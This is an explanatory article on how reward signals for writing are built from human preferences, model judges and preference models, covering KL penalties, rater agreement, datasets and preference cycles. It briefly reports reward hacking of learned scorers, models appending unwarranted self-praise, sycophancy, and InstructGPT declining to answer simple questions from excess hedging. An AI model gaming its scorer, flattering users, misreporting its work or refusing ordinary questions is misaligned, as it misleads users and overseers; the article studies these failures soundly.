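# Reward signals for writing and explanation from human preferences, model judges and debating critics

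## Why writing and explanation need a substitute for an answer key

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making those that score well more likely next time. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. In mathematics and programming, a short program can produce the score by comparing an answer with a known one or running the code. A story or an explanation of photosynthesis has no known answer to compare it with, so developers have based the score on people's choices between two texts, models that imitate those choices, or critics that argue over a text before a judge scores it. How well any of these measures the quality of the text is still an open question.

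### One round of training

A round has four steps.

1. The training program picks a request from a large collection, say a toast for a retiring colleague.
2. The writing model (the model in training, which research papers call the policy) produces several drafts. They differ because the model draws each next word at random from the probabilities it has assigned.
3. A scorer gives each draft a number, the reward.
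4. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights, so that drafts with higher rewards become more probable and drafts with lower rewards less so.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, describes generating 16 drafts for each of 32 questions at every training step, over 10,400 steps. That comes to more than five million drafts, far more than any panel of readers could read.

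The training loop needs a score for each answer but no example of a good one, which is convenient where good examples are scarce. Because the score is the only signal, training neither rewards nor penalizes anything the scorer overlooks.

### Where a program can do the scoring

For mathematics, DeepSeek required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with the correct one. For programming contests, a compiler ran the code against test cases. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents the rule in its simplest form, which gives +1 to an answer equivalent to the known one and −1 to anything else.

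An invented example shows what goes wrong when we try this on an explanation. A writing model is asked to explain the Moon's phases to a twelve-year-old and produces three drafts.

- **Draft A** is correct and plain. The Sun always lights one half of the Moon, and as the Moon travels round the Earth we see more or less of the lit half.
- **Draft B** is vivid. It describes the Earth's shadow sliding over the Moon like a curtain across a stage. It is also wrong: the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, and the phases have nothing to do with it.
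- **Draft C** is correct and several times longer than Draft A. It ends by declaring itself clear, engaging and perfectly suited to a twelve-year-old.

A program could count a draft's words or estimate its reading age. It could also mark down any draft containing the phrase "Earth's shadow", which would catch Draft B but also a careful draft that mentions the shadow to say it is not the cause. A language model given a list of facts would do that check better. Neither method establishes whether a twelve-year-old would understand from the draft why there is a crescent tonight.

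Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum of how easily answers can be checked, with mathematics and code at one end, questions from many subjects with loosely worded answers in the middle, and creative writing and long conversations at the other end. The facts in an explanation lie near the checkable end, while its clarity lies near the other. Even a story has a few checkable parts, such as whether it includes the bear and the seal that the request asked for, but hardly anyone would call a story good just because it includes them.

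One way to handle the range is to switch scorers according to the task. *OPERA* (2026) does this in a single formula:

$$
R=\begin{cases}1 \text{ if the final answer matches the known one, and } 0 \text{ if not,} & \text{for objective tasks}\\ \alpha R_{\text{ppl}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{self}}, & \text{for open-ended tasks}\end{cases}
$$

The second line mixes two scores, weighted by $\alpha$. $R_{\text{ppl}}$ is based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and the combined score rewards the usefulness of the model's reasoning as well as the final text. But the switch applies to whole domains, so if the Moon request goes into the open-ended branch, its facts are not checked separately.

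### Learning the score from people's choices

The usual substitute for an answer key is a reward learned from human preferences, a method that predates current models and was first used outside text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, and for which nobody knows how to write down a reward. Their best-known example was a backflip by a one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice, and the network's score served as the reward. The robot learned to do backflips and land upright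 after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The network in the middle is needed because reinforcement learning systems of this kind require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the learned reward cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of about a thousand.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made the move to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a model to summarise and to continue passages from books in a cheerful or richly descriptive style. For style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People preferred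 the summaries from their smaller model trained with human feedback to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe to all kinds of requests to produce the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate. They then ranked several of its drafts for the same request, and a preference model (a network that gives each draft a single score) learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that scored higher. Much of the work was open-ended, since generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests that customers had sent in.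 The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

### The objective, and a charge for drifting away

With a scorer in hand, the obvious aim is to make the average reward as high as possible. Ziegler and colleagues begin from exactly that and then subtract something. The objective, which the later work took over, is

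$$
J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]
$$

Here $x$ is a request from the collection $D$, and $y$ is a draft. The writing model $\pi$ produces draft $y$ for request $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The scorer gives the draft a score of $r(x,y)$, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and the drafts that the current writing model produces for them.

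The term with the logarithm is the KL penalty. Its average is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Small shifts in word probability add up quickly over a whole text. If training makes each word of a 300-word draft one per cent more probable, the whole draft becomes about twenty times more probable. The logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from the draft's reward.

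The main reason to penalize drift is that a learned scorer is reliable only on drafts like those it was trained on. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in the game of Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The penalty keeps the writing model close to the kind of draft where the scores are reliable. Stiennon and colleagues add that it discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer for everything.

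Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style, and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They expected that, without the penalty, optimizing for a positive-sentiment score would produce incoherent text. So the starting model, not the reward, supplied a good part of what made those continuations readable, and the penalty preserved it.

However, the penalty lowers a draft's reward for differing from what the starting model would have written, whether or not the difference is an improvement. If the starting model rarely explains anything as plainly as Draft A, the penalty lowers Draft A's reward too. It can also fail to protect abilities that the training requests do not exercise. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models got worse at some standard language tests, and that a larger $\beta$ did not fully fix this on two of them. Adding the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim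 D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi(x)]$ worked better. This term rewards the model for still assigning high probability to ordinary text from its original training data $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, with $\gamma$ setting the weight.

### Why the question came back after 2024

For a few years, language models were usually trained on rewards learned from preferences, for all tasks. Training on checkable answers then overtook this approach. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's errors.

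R1-Zero was of limited use for writing, so for the full R1 model DeepSeek added writing examples and a preference model trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another of its language models. DeepSeek used the preference model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that training on that signal for longer could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero had trained on its rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. The two runs differ in too many ways to make this a controlled comparison, but it does show that a learned scorer can be good enough to improve a model for a while and still not good enough to train against for long.

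Much of the work since then tries to close that gap. Jia and colleagues set out to make training on creative writing as stable and long-running as training on mathematics. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a scorer for stories, lists others' approaches: language models as judges, scorers that reason before they decide, written criteria, and models that reward themselves. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, which critics now call "AI slop". It proposes learning a reward that recognises expert writing.

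### Choice, prediction and quality

Treating "the reward" as a measure of how good a text is conflates three things: which draft readers choose, which draft a scorer predicts they would choose, and the text's own merits and faults, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

All three can differ on the Moon request. A reader who doesn't know what causes the phases may well choose Draft B, which is the most fun and gives no sign of being wrong. A scorer trained on many comparisons in which the longer text won may rank Draft C first, even if few readers would. A child would learn most from Draft A. Draft C is also realistic. Jia and colleagues report that models trained on human preferences often append long passages on how well the answer meets the request, even when it does not.

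The gap between the scorer and the readers is the easier one to measure. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the cases where the edit also made the summary shorter. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger of the two scorers rated it higher only 62.6% of the time. The scorer had learned to give more weight to length than the people it was supposed to imitate did.

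Evidence on whether readers' choices track quality is harder to get, because someone has to define quality. Ziegler and colleagues used their own judgement as the standard. Their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the hired labellers liked this, possibly because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate. When choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% for one another and 25% for guessing. Ouyang and colleagues suspect a similar effect behind InstructGPT's habit of hedging. They had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the model went on to hedge even on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it at high speed, which it declined to predict.

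Better instructions help. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better. But that figure measures how well the labellers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. They could at least define a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else. They warned that researchers' own labels are probably the wrong gold standard where the goal is more complex and people may disagree about it.

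## Collecting the comparisons

A preference model learns from recorded choices, so how developers collect those choices determines much of what the model will reward. They have to decide whom to ask, which drafts to compare, how to word the question and how many people should answer it.

### Whom to ask

Hired raters, such as InstructGPT's contractors, are the most direct source of comparisons, because their employer can train them and answer their questions. For creative writing, researchers often want more specialised readers. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 people who had passed a test in criticising sample texts, then trained them for eight hours. The training included 50 practice examples, and the raters discussed as a group any they disagreed on. The resulting dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, holds 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, in genres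 from poetry to product manuals. Such datasets stay small because careful reading is expensive.

Readers' votes on a forum are far cheaper. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and upvote the ones they like. Two stories for the same prompt make a pair, and the one with more votes counts as preferred. Raw vote counts are misleading in several ways, so the researchers filtered them.

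1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, where chance plays a large part, and also very short and very long ones.
2. They dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.
3. An early story has more time to gather votes. They therefore kept a pair only if the winner had appeared after the loser and overtaken it.
4. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

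This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. Looser filters would have left about a million. But the voters weren't answering a set question, and people also upvote for social reasons. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When they read 50 pairs themselves, the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. A scorer trained on these votes learns what is popular on that forum, which may not include slow, quiet stories.

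Comparisons can also come from experts' edits. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses LAMP, a collection of paragraphs by language models in which professional writers corrected the weak passages. Each edited version counts as better than its original. LAMP has 1,282 such pairs, with paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. The two versions differ only where an expert saw something to fix, so each pair gives some information about what was wrong. Edits give less information about faults that require starting over, such as a dull idea for a story.

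The largest collections get most of their labels from models or from assumptions. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used four procedures to collect roughly 100,000 pairs (93,729 by its detailed count) to train a story scorer called StoryReward.

- **Readership, about 6,000 pairs.** Both stories are by people, from the Chinese site Douban, and share a genre or an author's column. The more widely read story wins. A language model then invents a premise that fits both, to stand in for the request.
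- **Rewriting, about 30,000 pairs.** A model rewrites part of a human story, for instance the ending. The original wins.
- **Guided continuation, about 10,000 pairs.** Two models get the same premise, but only one sees how the human author went on. The model with the extra help wins.
- **Model labels, about half of the total.** Models write both stories, and usually another model picks the winner.

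Only the first group records what readers did. The second and third depend on assumptions about which text is better, and the researchers checked each assumption on just 20 samples. The rewriting assumption looks doubtful for some of the instructions they published. One is to make plain narration more "evocative, poetic, and rhythmical", and another is to add a character's inner conflicts. A model that did this well could improve the passage, but the rewrite would still be labeled as the worse text in the data.

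### What to show them

As a precaution, raters usually see the request and two drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains a small model to write stories, describes swapping the order of the two stories at random, so that a habit of picking the first one does not favour either side.

Choosing the drafts is harder, because if the winners and losers differ in some obvious way that has little to do with quality, a scorer can learn that difference and ignore the rest. Xia and colleagues first paired human stories with models' stories, and the resulting scorer found the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, where chance would be 25%. They suspect that it had learned to recognise superficial signs of human writing, so they introduced guided continuation, in which a model writes both texts.

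Ying and colleagues wanted raters to judge style and originality, so they first removed drafts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the request, about 15% of the total. In the remaining pairs, the winning English drafts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. The medians are much closer, at about 960 and 790. A scorer that preferred longer texts could still choose the winning draft in some pairs.

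### Why compare two texts

Comparing drafts avoids a problem with marking each one out of ten, which is that raters use the scale differently. A strict reader's 6 may mean the same as a generous reader's 8, and anyone's standards can drift over a long afternoon. Two readers with different standards can still agree that Draft A is better than Draft C.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of the aesthetic quality of images, tested how much this matters. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports on annotators who both compared and rated the same material. To put the two methods on an equal footing, the researchers turned each person's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

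$$
\kappa=\frac{P-P_{\text{chance}}}{1-P_{\text{chance}}}
$$

Here $P$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Direct comparisons reached a $\kappa$ of 0.373, and the converted ratings reached 0.306. So comparing helped, but not much, and we don't yet know whether the gap is the same for prose.

A comparison does not record how much better the winner was, or why. The data show the same "A over B" whether Draft A was slightly better or Draft B was hopeless. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu add that two drafts may differ in several respects at once, and that both may be poor. The usual procedure does not let the rater reject both.

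Collecting more detailed preferences can recover some of this. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) describes a study in which raters gave separate preferences for instruction following and overall quality, each on a five-level scale. Rankings help too, since a ranking of four drafts contains six comparisons.

Ying and colleagues instead derived comparisons from scores. Their raters scored each draft from 0 to 3, using a description of each score. A 3 could appear in a literary magazine, and a 2 resembles a sound but predictable university essay. A 1 follows a rigid template, perhaps with a subheading on every paragraph, or uses words like "quantum" where there is no science. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on which draft was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

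### How the question changes the winner

Suppose we show raters the three explanations of the Moon's phases from the previous section and let them choose between each two.

- **"Which do you prefer?"** As before, the vivid Draft B may well win among raters who don't know what causes the phases.
- **"Which is more accurate?"** Draft B should now lose, provided the raters know the subject or can look it up. Drafts A and C are both correct, so strictly they tie. If raters have to choose, many will probably pick Draft C, because it is longer and states more correct facts.
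- **"Which would a twelve-year-old understand?"** Draft A has the best chance. But adult raters are now guessing about someone else, and a better procedure would have children read the drafts and then explain the crescent themselves.

Each of the three texts therefore wins under a different set of answers, and scorers trained on different sets would lead a writing model to write differently.

Real readers' preferences can also depend on which question they are asked. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed people pairs of excerpts in the style of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. They asked which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, 516 college-educated general readers had no significant preference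 on style, but they favoured the models' excerpts on quality, choosing them between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model.

### What OpenAI's raters do now

Cox (2026) reported in September, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and to rate and critique its replies. His investigation, for the news site 404 Media, drew on leaked internal documents. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

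According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer reads an anonymised conversation and a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, then writes down what the user was trying to achieve. The reviewer then critiques several versions of the reply and rates each from one to seven. This supplies some of what a bare choice between replies leaves out, since the scores show how far apart the replies are and the critique gives reasons.

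Many of the faults reviewers mark down concern how a reply is written. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists "AI-speak", a patronising tone, too many emojis and sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user). ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that it likes to do something "as a chef", since it has no such experience. Reviewers also judge whether the reply answers the question. They flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, so Tom's Hardware supposes that other teams grade it.

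Under these rules Draft C would probably lose points for praising itself. Draft B would lose points for its error only if the reviewer spotted it, and plenty of adults believe that the Earth's shadow causes the phases.

The pay is reportedly over $50 an hour, but one reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Changing guidelines also affect the data. If the rule on emojis changes in June, a careful reviewer may give the same reply a 6 in May and a 4 in July. If the two months are pooled without a record of which rules applied, the reviewer will look inconsistent.

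### How often raters agree

In 2022, the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If both drafts are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% corresponds to a $\kappa$ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.46. Recent figures for creative writing fall both above and below that. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, three expert annotators compared 500 pairs of stories, and any two annotators agreed on between 76.8% and 84.8% of the pairs. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects results from many earlier studies, some of which used $\alpha$, another measure that corrects for chance.

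| What readers judged | Who judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better story overall | 3 experts | κ = 0.55 | *Rubric Curriculum RL* |
| Better-written excerpt | 28 readers with a creative-writing degree | κ = 0.41 | Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon |
| Better-written excerpt | 516 general readers | κ = 0.08 | Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon |
| Suspense | 5 raters | α = 0.52–0.57 | *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* |
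| Readability | 7 raters | median κ = 0.50 | *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* |
| Funniness | 7 joke writers | α = 0.40 | *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* |
| Funniness | crowd workers | α = 0.12 | *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* |

These numbers depend on the texts as well as the readers. The 0.41 for readers with a creative-writing degree comes from excerpts by models that had received only instructions and examples. The figure rose to 0.67 when the models had also trained on the author's complete works. None of these numbers is a fixed limit on how far people can agree about writing.

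### Carelessness and taste

An agreement rate of 73% can arise in two different ways. In the first, every pair has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx 0.73$ of cases. In the second, nobody makes mistakes. Everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and tastes divide evenly on the rest, so the rate is $0.46+0.54\times 0.5=0.73$. Clearer instructions would help only in the first case, where the disagreement comes from mistakes.

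Asking the same people again would show which situation holds. Raters would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other in the first situation, but repeat their choices in the second. Collecting many answers for each pair would also work. In the first situation, every pair would split about 84 to 16, while in the second, some pairs would be unanimous and others would split evenly.

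Real data surely contain both random slips and differences in what readers value. Haste is one likely cause of slips. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report on a rater of Google's AI products who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that readers of stories by people and by models fall into two main types with different priorities, a pattern that random slips would not produce. One type, made up largely of lay readers, values rich language and accessible text.

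Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon likewise attribute the very low agreement among general readers, which they had expected, to diverse tastes. That is plausible, but inattentive reading would also produce a $\kappa$ of 0.08.

### How many answers for each pair

Studies vary widely in how many raters judge each pair. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* used one rater per pair for its preference study, and Ying and colleagues required two of three raters to agree. Fein and colleagues collected 10 to 13 answers for each pair when they checked their scorer on new stories.

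If the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, collecting more answers per pair improves accuracy. If each rater is right 84% of the time, the majority of three is right 93% of the time. But the same money would pay for single answers on three times as many pairs, and a model that learns from thousands of pairs can average out many random errors.

If the disagreement comes from taste, a majority vote removes information. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer one kind of story and 40% another. If one reader judges each pair, and different readers judge different pairs, the dataset preserves that split. With three readers per pair and a majority rule, the more popular kind wins about 65% of the time, and with a hundred readers it wins almost always. The labels then look far more consistent than the readers are. Discarding pairs without clear agreement has a similar effect.

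## Fitting a preference model to the comparisons

People do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants compared the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it only slightly better. Ten people are too few to show how much of the disagreement between raters comes from differences in taste, but some of it evidently comes from inconsistency, which seems to increase as two texts get closer in appeal. A preference model therefore predicts the probability that a reader will choose one draft over another.

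### From strengths to scores

The usual formula for this probability comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. *TODO* (2024), a paper on comparisons with three possible outcomes, starts from its simplest form. Each competitor has a positive strength $\lambda$, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

$$
P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}
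$$

If Draft A is three times as strong as Draft B, it wins three times out of four. A neural network's output can be negative, so developers let the network produce the logarithm of the strength, $r=\ln\lambda$, and call that the score. Substituting $\lambda=e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$
P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)
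$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Training needs a measure of how badly the scores predict what readers did. For each comparison, that measure is the loss

$$
\text{loss}=-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})
$$

The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reader's actual choice. Minimizing the total loss finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

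| Gap between the scores | Chance that the higher-scoring draft wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A confident wrong prediction increases the loss far more than a confident correct one reduces it. Each comparison also pushes the chosen draft's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome. The strength is 0.27 if the chosen draft was already ahead by 1 and 0.73 if it was behind by 1. Suppose that Draft A wins 73% of its comparisons with Draft B. When A is ahead by 1, the frequent weak pushes from its wins balance the rarer strong pushes from its losses, so the gap settles there and the prediction matches the win rate. If Draft A wins every time, there are no opposing pushes and the gap keeps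 growing, unless training also penalizes large scores.

### Getting a score out of a language model

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses that list to calculate probabilities for the next word. To make a scorer, developers add a layer that calculates a score as a weighted sum of the numbers the model produces at the end of the draft. Fein and colleagues did this for their Reddit stories and then trained all the model's weights, including those in the new layer. The model scores each story separately, and the loss is calculated from both scores. Their best scorer of this kind picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version at the Chinese company Tencent, trained with the same loss on 200,000 human comparisons of creative writing. The team used its score as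 part of the reward for a writing model.

The same formula works with a scorer simple enough to inspect. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long explanatory answers, many of them from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. For a sample of about 5,000 pairs, they used automatic tools to rate each answer on nine qualities, such as coherence and factuality, and fitted one weight to each quality. This amounts to a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of nine ratings, and it predicted readers' choices about as well as leading language models did. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights. Factuality had only a moderate weight, so a scorer like this might rate Draft B too highly, because its account of the Moon's phases is coherent but wrong. However, the tools that measure factuality make mistakes, which would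 also lower its weight.

### Only differences have meaning

Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. The amount added can even vary from one request to another, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, since the two drafts in a comparison always answer the same request. So if a toast for a retiring colleague scores 4 and an explanation of the Moon's phases scores 2, the comparisons give no reason to call the toast better written. Some developers shift the scores to average zero for each request. This doesn't change which writing model is best under the objective with the KL penalty, since every draft for a request gains or loses the same amount.

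The gap between two drafts' scores determines how often the model predicts readers will prefer the higher-scoring one. Doubling all the scores would turn a predicted 73% into 88%. A large gap shows only that readers would nearly always choose one draft over the other, so two dreadful stories can be 3 points apart.

### What the formula assumes about other pairs

Suppose readers choose Draft B over Draft A in 70% of comparisons, and Draft A over Draft C in 70%. The odds are 7 to 3 each time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. The gap between B and C must then be 1.69 and the odds multiply to 49 to 9, so the model predicts that readers will choose B over C in 84% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two.

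This is very useful when most pairs have no data, but the prediction can be wrong. Suppose that 40% of readers rank the drafts B-A-C, 30% rank them C-B-A and 30% rank them A-C-B. Then 70% prefer B to A and 70% prefer A to C, but only 40% prefer B to C. A different mix of rankings could produce the same two 70% figures with every reader preferring B to C.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the formula does not fit, training recovers the scores whose predictions are closest on average to the real choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each pair is weighted by how often readers compared it. Suppose readers choose B over A, A over C and B over C, each in 70% of comparisons, with equal numbers for each pair. The best fit predicts 64%, 64% and 76%, which gets the order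 right but all three probabilities wrong. If most of the comparisons had been between B and C, the prediction for that pair would have been more accurate and the other two less accurate.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the formula fits exactly. This happens when, for each request, the winners come from one source and the losers independently from another. The ideal score is then

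$$
r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}
$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the winning and losing sources would produce draft $y$ for request $x$. Anything that tells the sources apart raises or lowers this score, whether or not it has to do with quality. A scorer like Xia and colleagues' first one, which may have learned only to spot human writing, could therefore fit its data very well.

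### Preference cycles

Three readers might rank the drafts A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each reader is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three drafts the same score, because each has won exactly half of its comparisons, and so it predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, while a model that predicted the true two-thirds probabilities would achieve 0.64. A developer watching only the loss could easily miss a difference this small.

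A three-way tie is quite a reasonable verdict on which draft is best overall, but it makes the data look as if readers had no preferences at all. Reinforcement learning on these scores would not favour any of the three drafts.

It is unclear how often this happens with writing. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can represent the majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that when at least three readers each rank all the drafts, and chance plays a part in their rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of drafts grows. But a single cycle among thousands of drafts satisfies the theorem, and that cycle could involve three nearly equal drafts and do little damage.

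The evidence about the choices of language models, which supply many of the labels in large collections, is more direct. Suppose A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Under any model that gives each item one score and adds independent random noise, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by having seven language models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for noise around a single ordering to explain. Differences in wording and presentation order did not explain them either.

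Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several orderings, each internally consistent. Their mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which picks one of several sets of scores at random before each choice, often predicted the choices better than a single set did. But some models also seemed to need several orderings to compare the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order, so patchy knowledge can evidently produce the same pattern as having several sets of preferences.

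There is still a practical case for keeping the single score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of preference models, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to noisy, partly cyclic preferences. According to the paper, cycles tend to arise from near ties, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and groups of annotators who disagree. Its developers correct or give less weight to choices that form cycles and contradict a trusted scorer. This is sensible when those choices are mistakes, but comparisons between stories normally have several defensible answers, so the same procedure could remove real differences in taste.

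### Pooling readers who disagree

Readers can disagree without producing a cycle, and the fit then looks deceptively normal. Suppose 60% of readers rank the three drafts B-A-C and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order, C-A-B. Every pair splits 60 to 40, and the best fit gives B, A and C scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. These scores match the majority's ranking with small gaps, but they could just as well come from a population where everyone leans slightly towards B. A writing model trained on them moves towards B, the draft that 40% of readers like least.

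Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as one case of a wider problem, which they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but that the scorer cannot see, such as who the reader was or which question the reader was answering. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks drafts by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

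$$
BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a \text{ over } b)
$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of drafts, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of drafts, and a draft counts as beating itself half the time. The Borda count is a draft's average chance of beating a draft in the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a scorer that can give any draft any score.

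The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of readers rank three drafts A-B-C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B-C-A. Draft A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. Draft B beats A in only 40% but beats C every time, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. The scorer therefore puts B first. Without draft C, it would put A first. The choice of drafts to compare can therefore change the winner even when no reader changes their mind.

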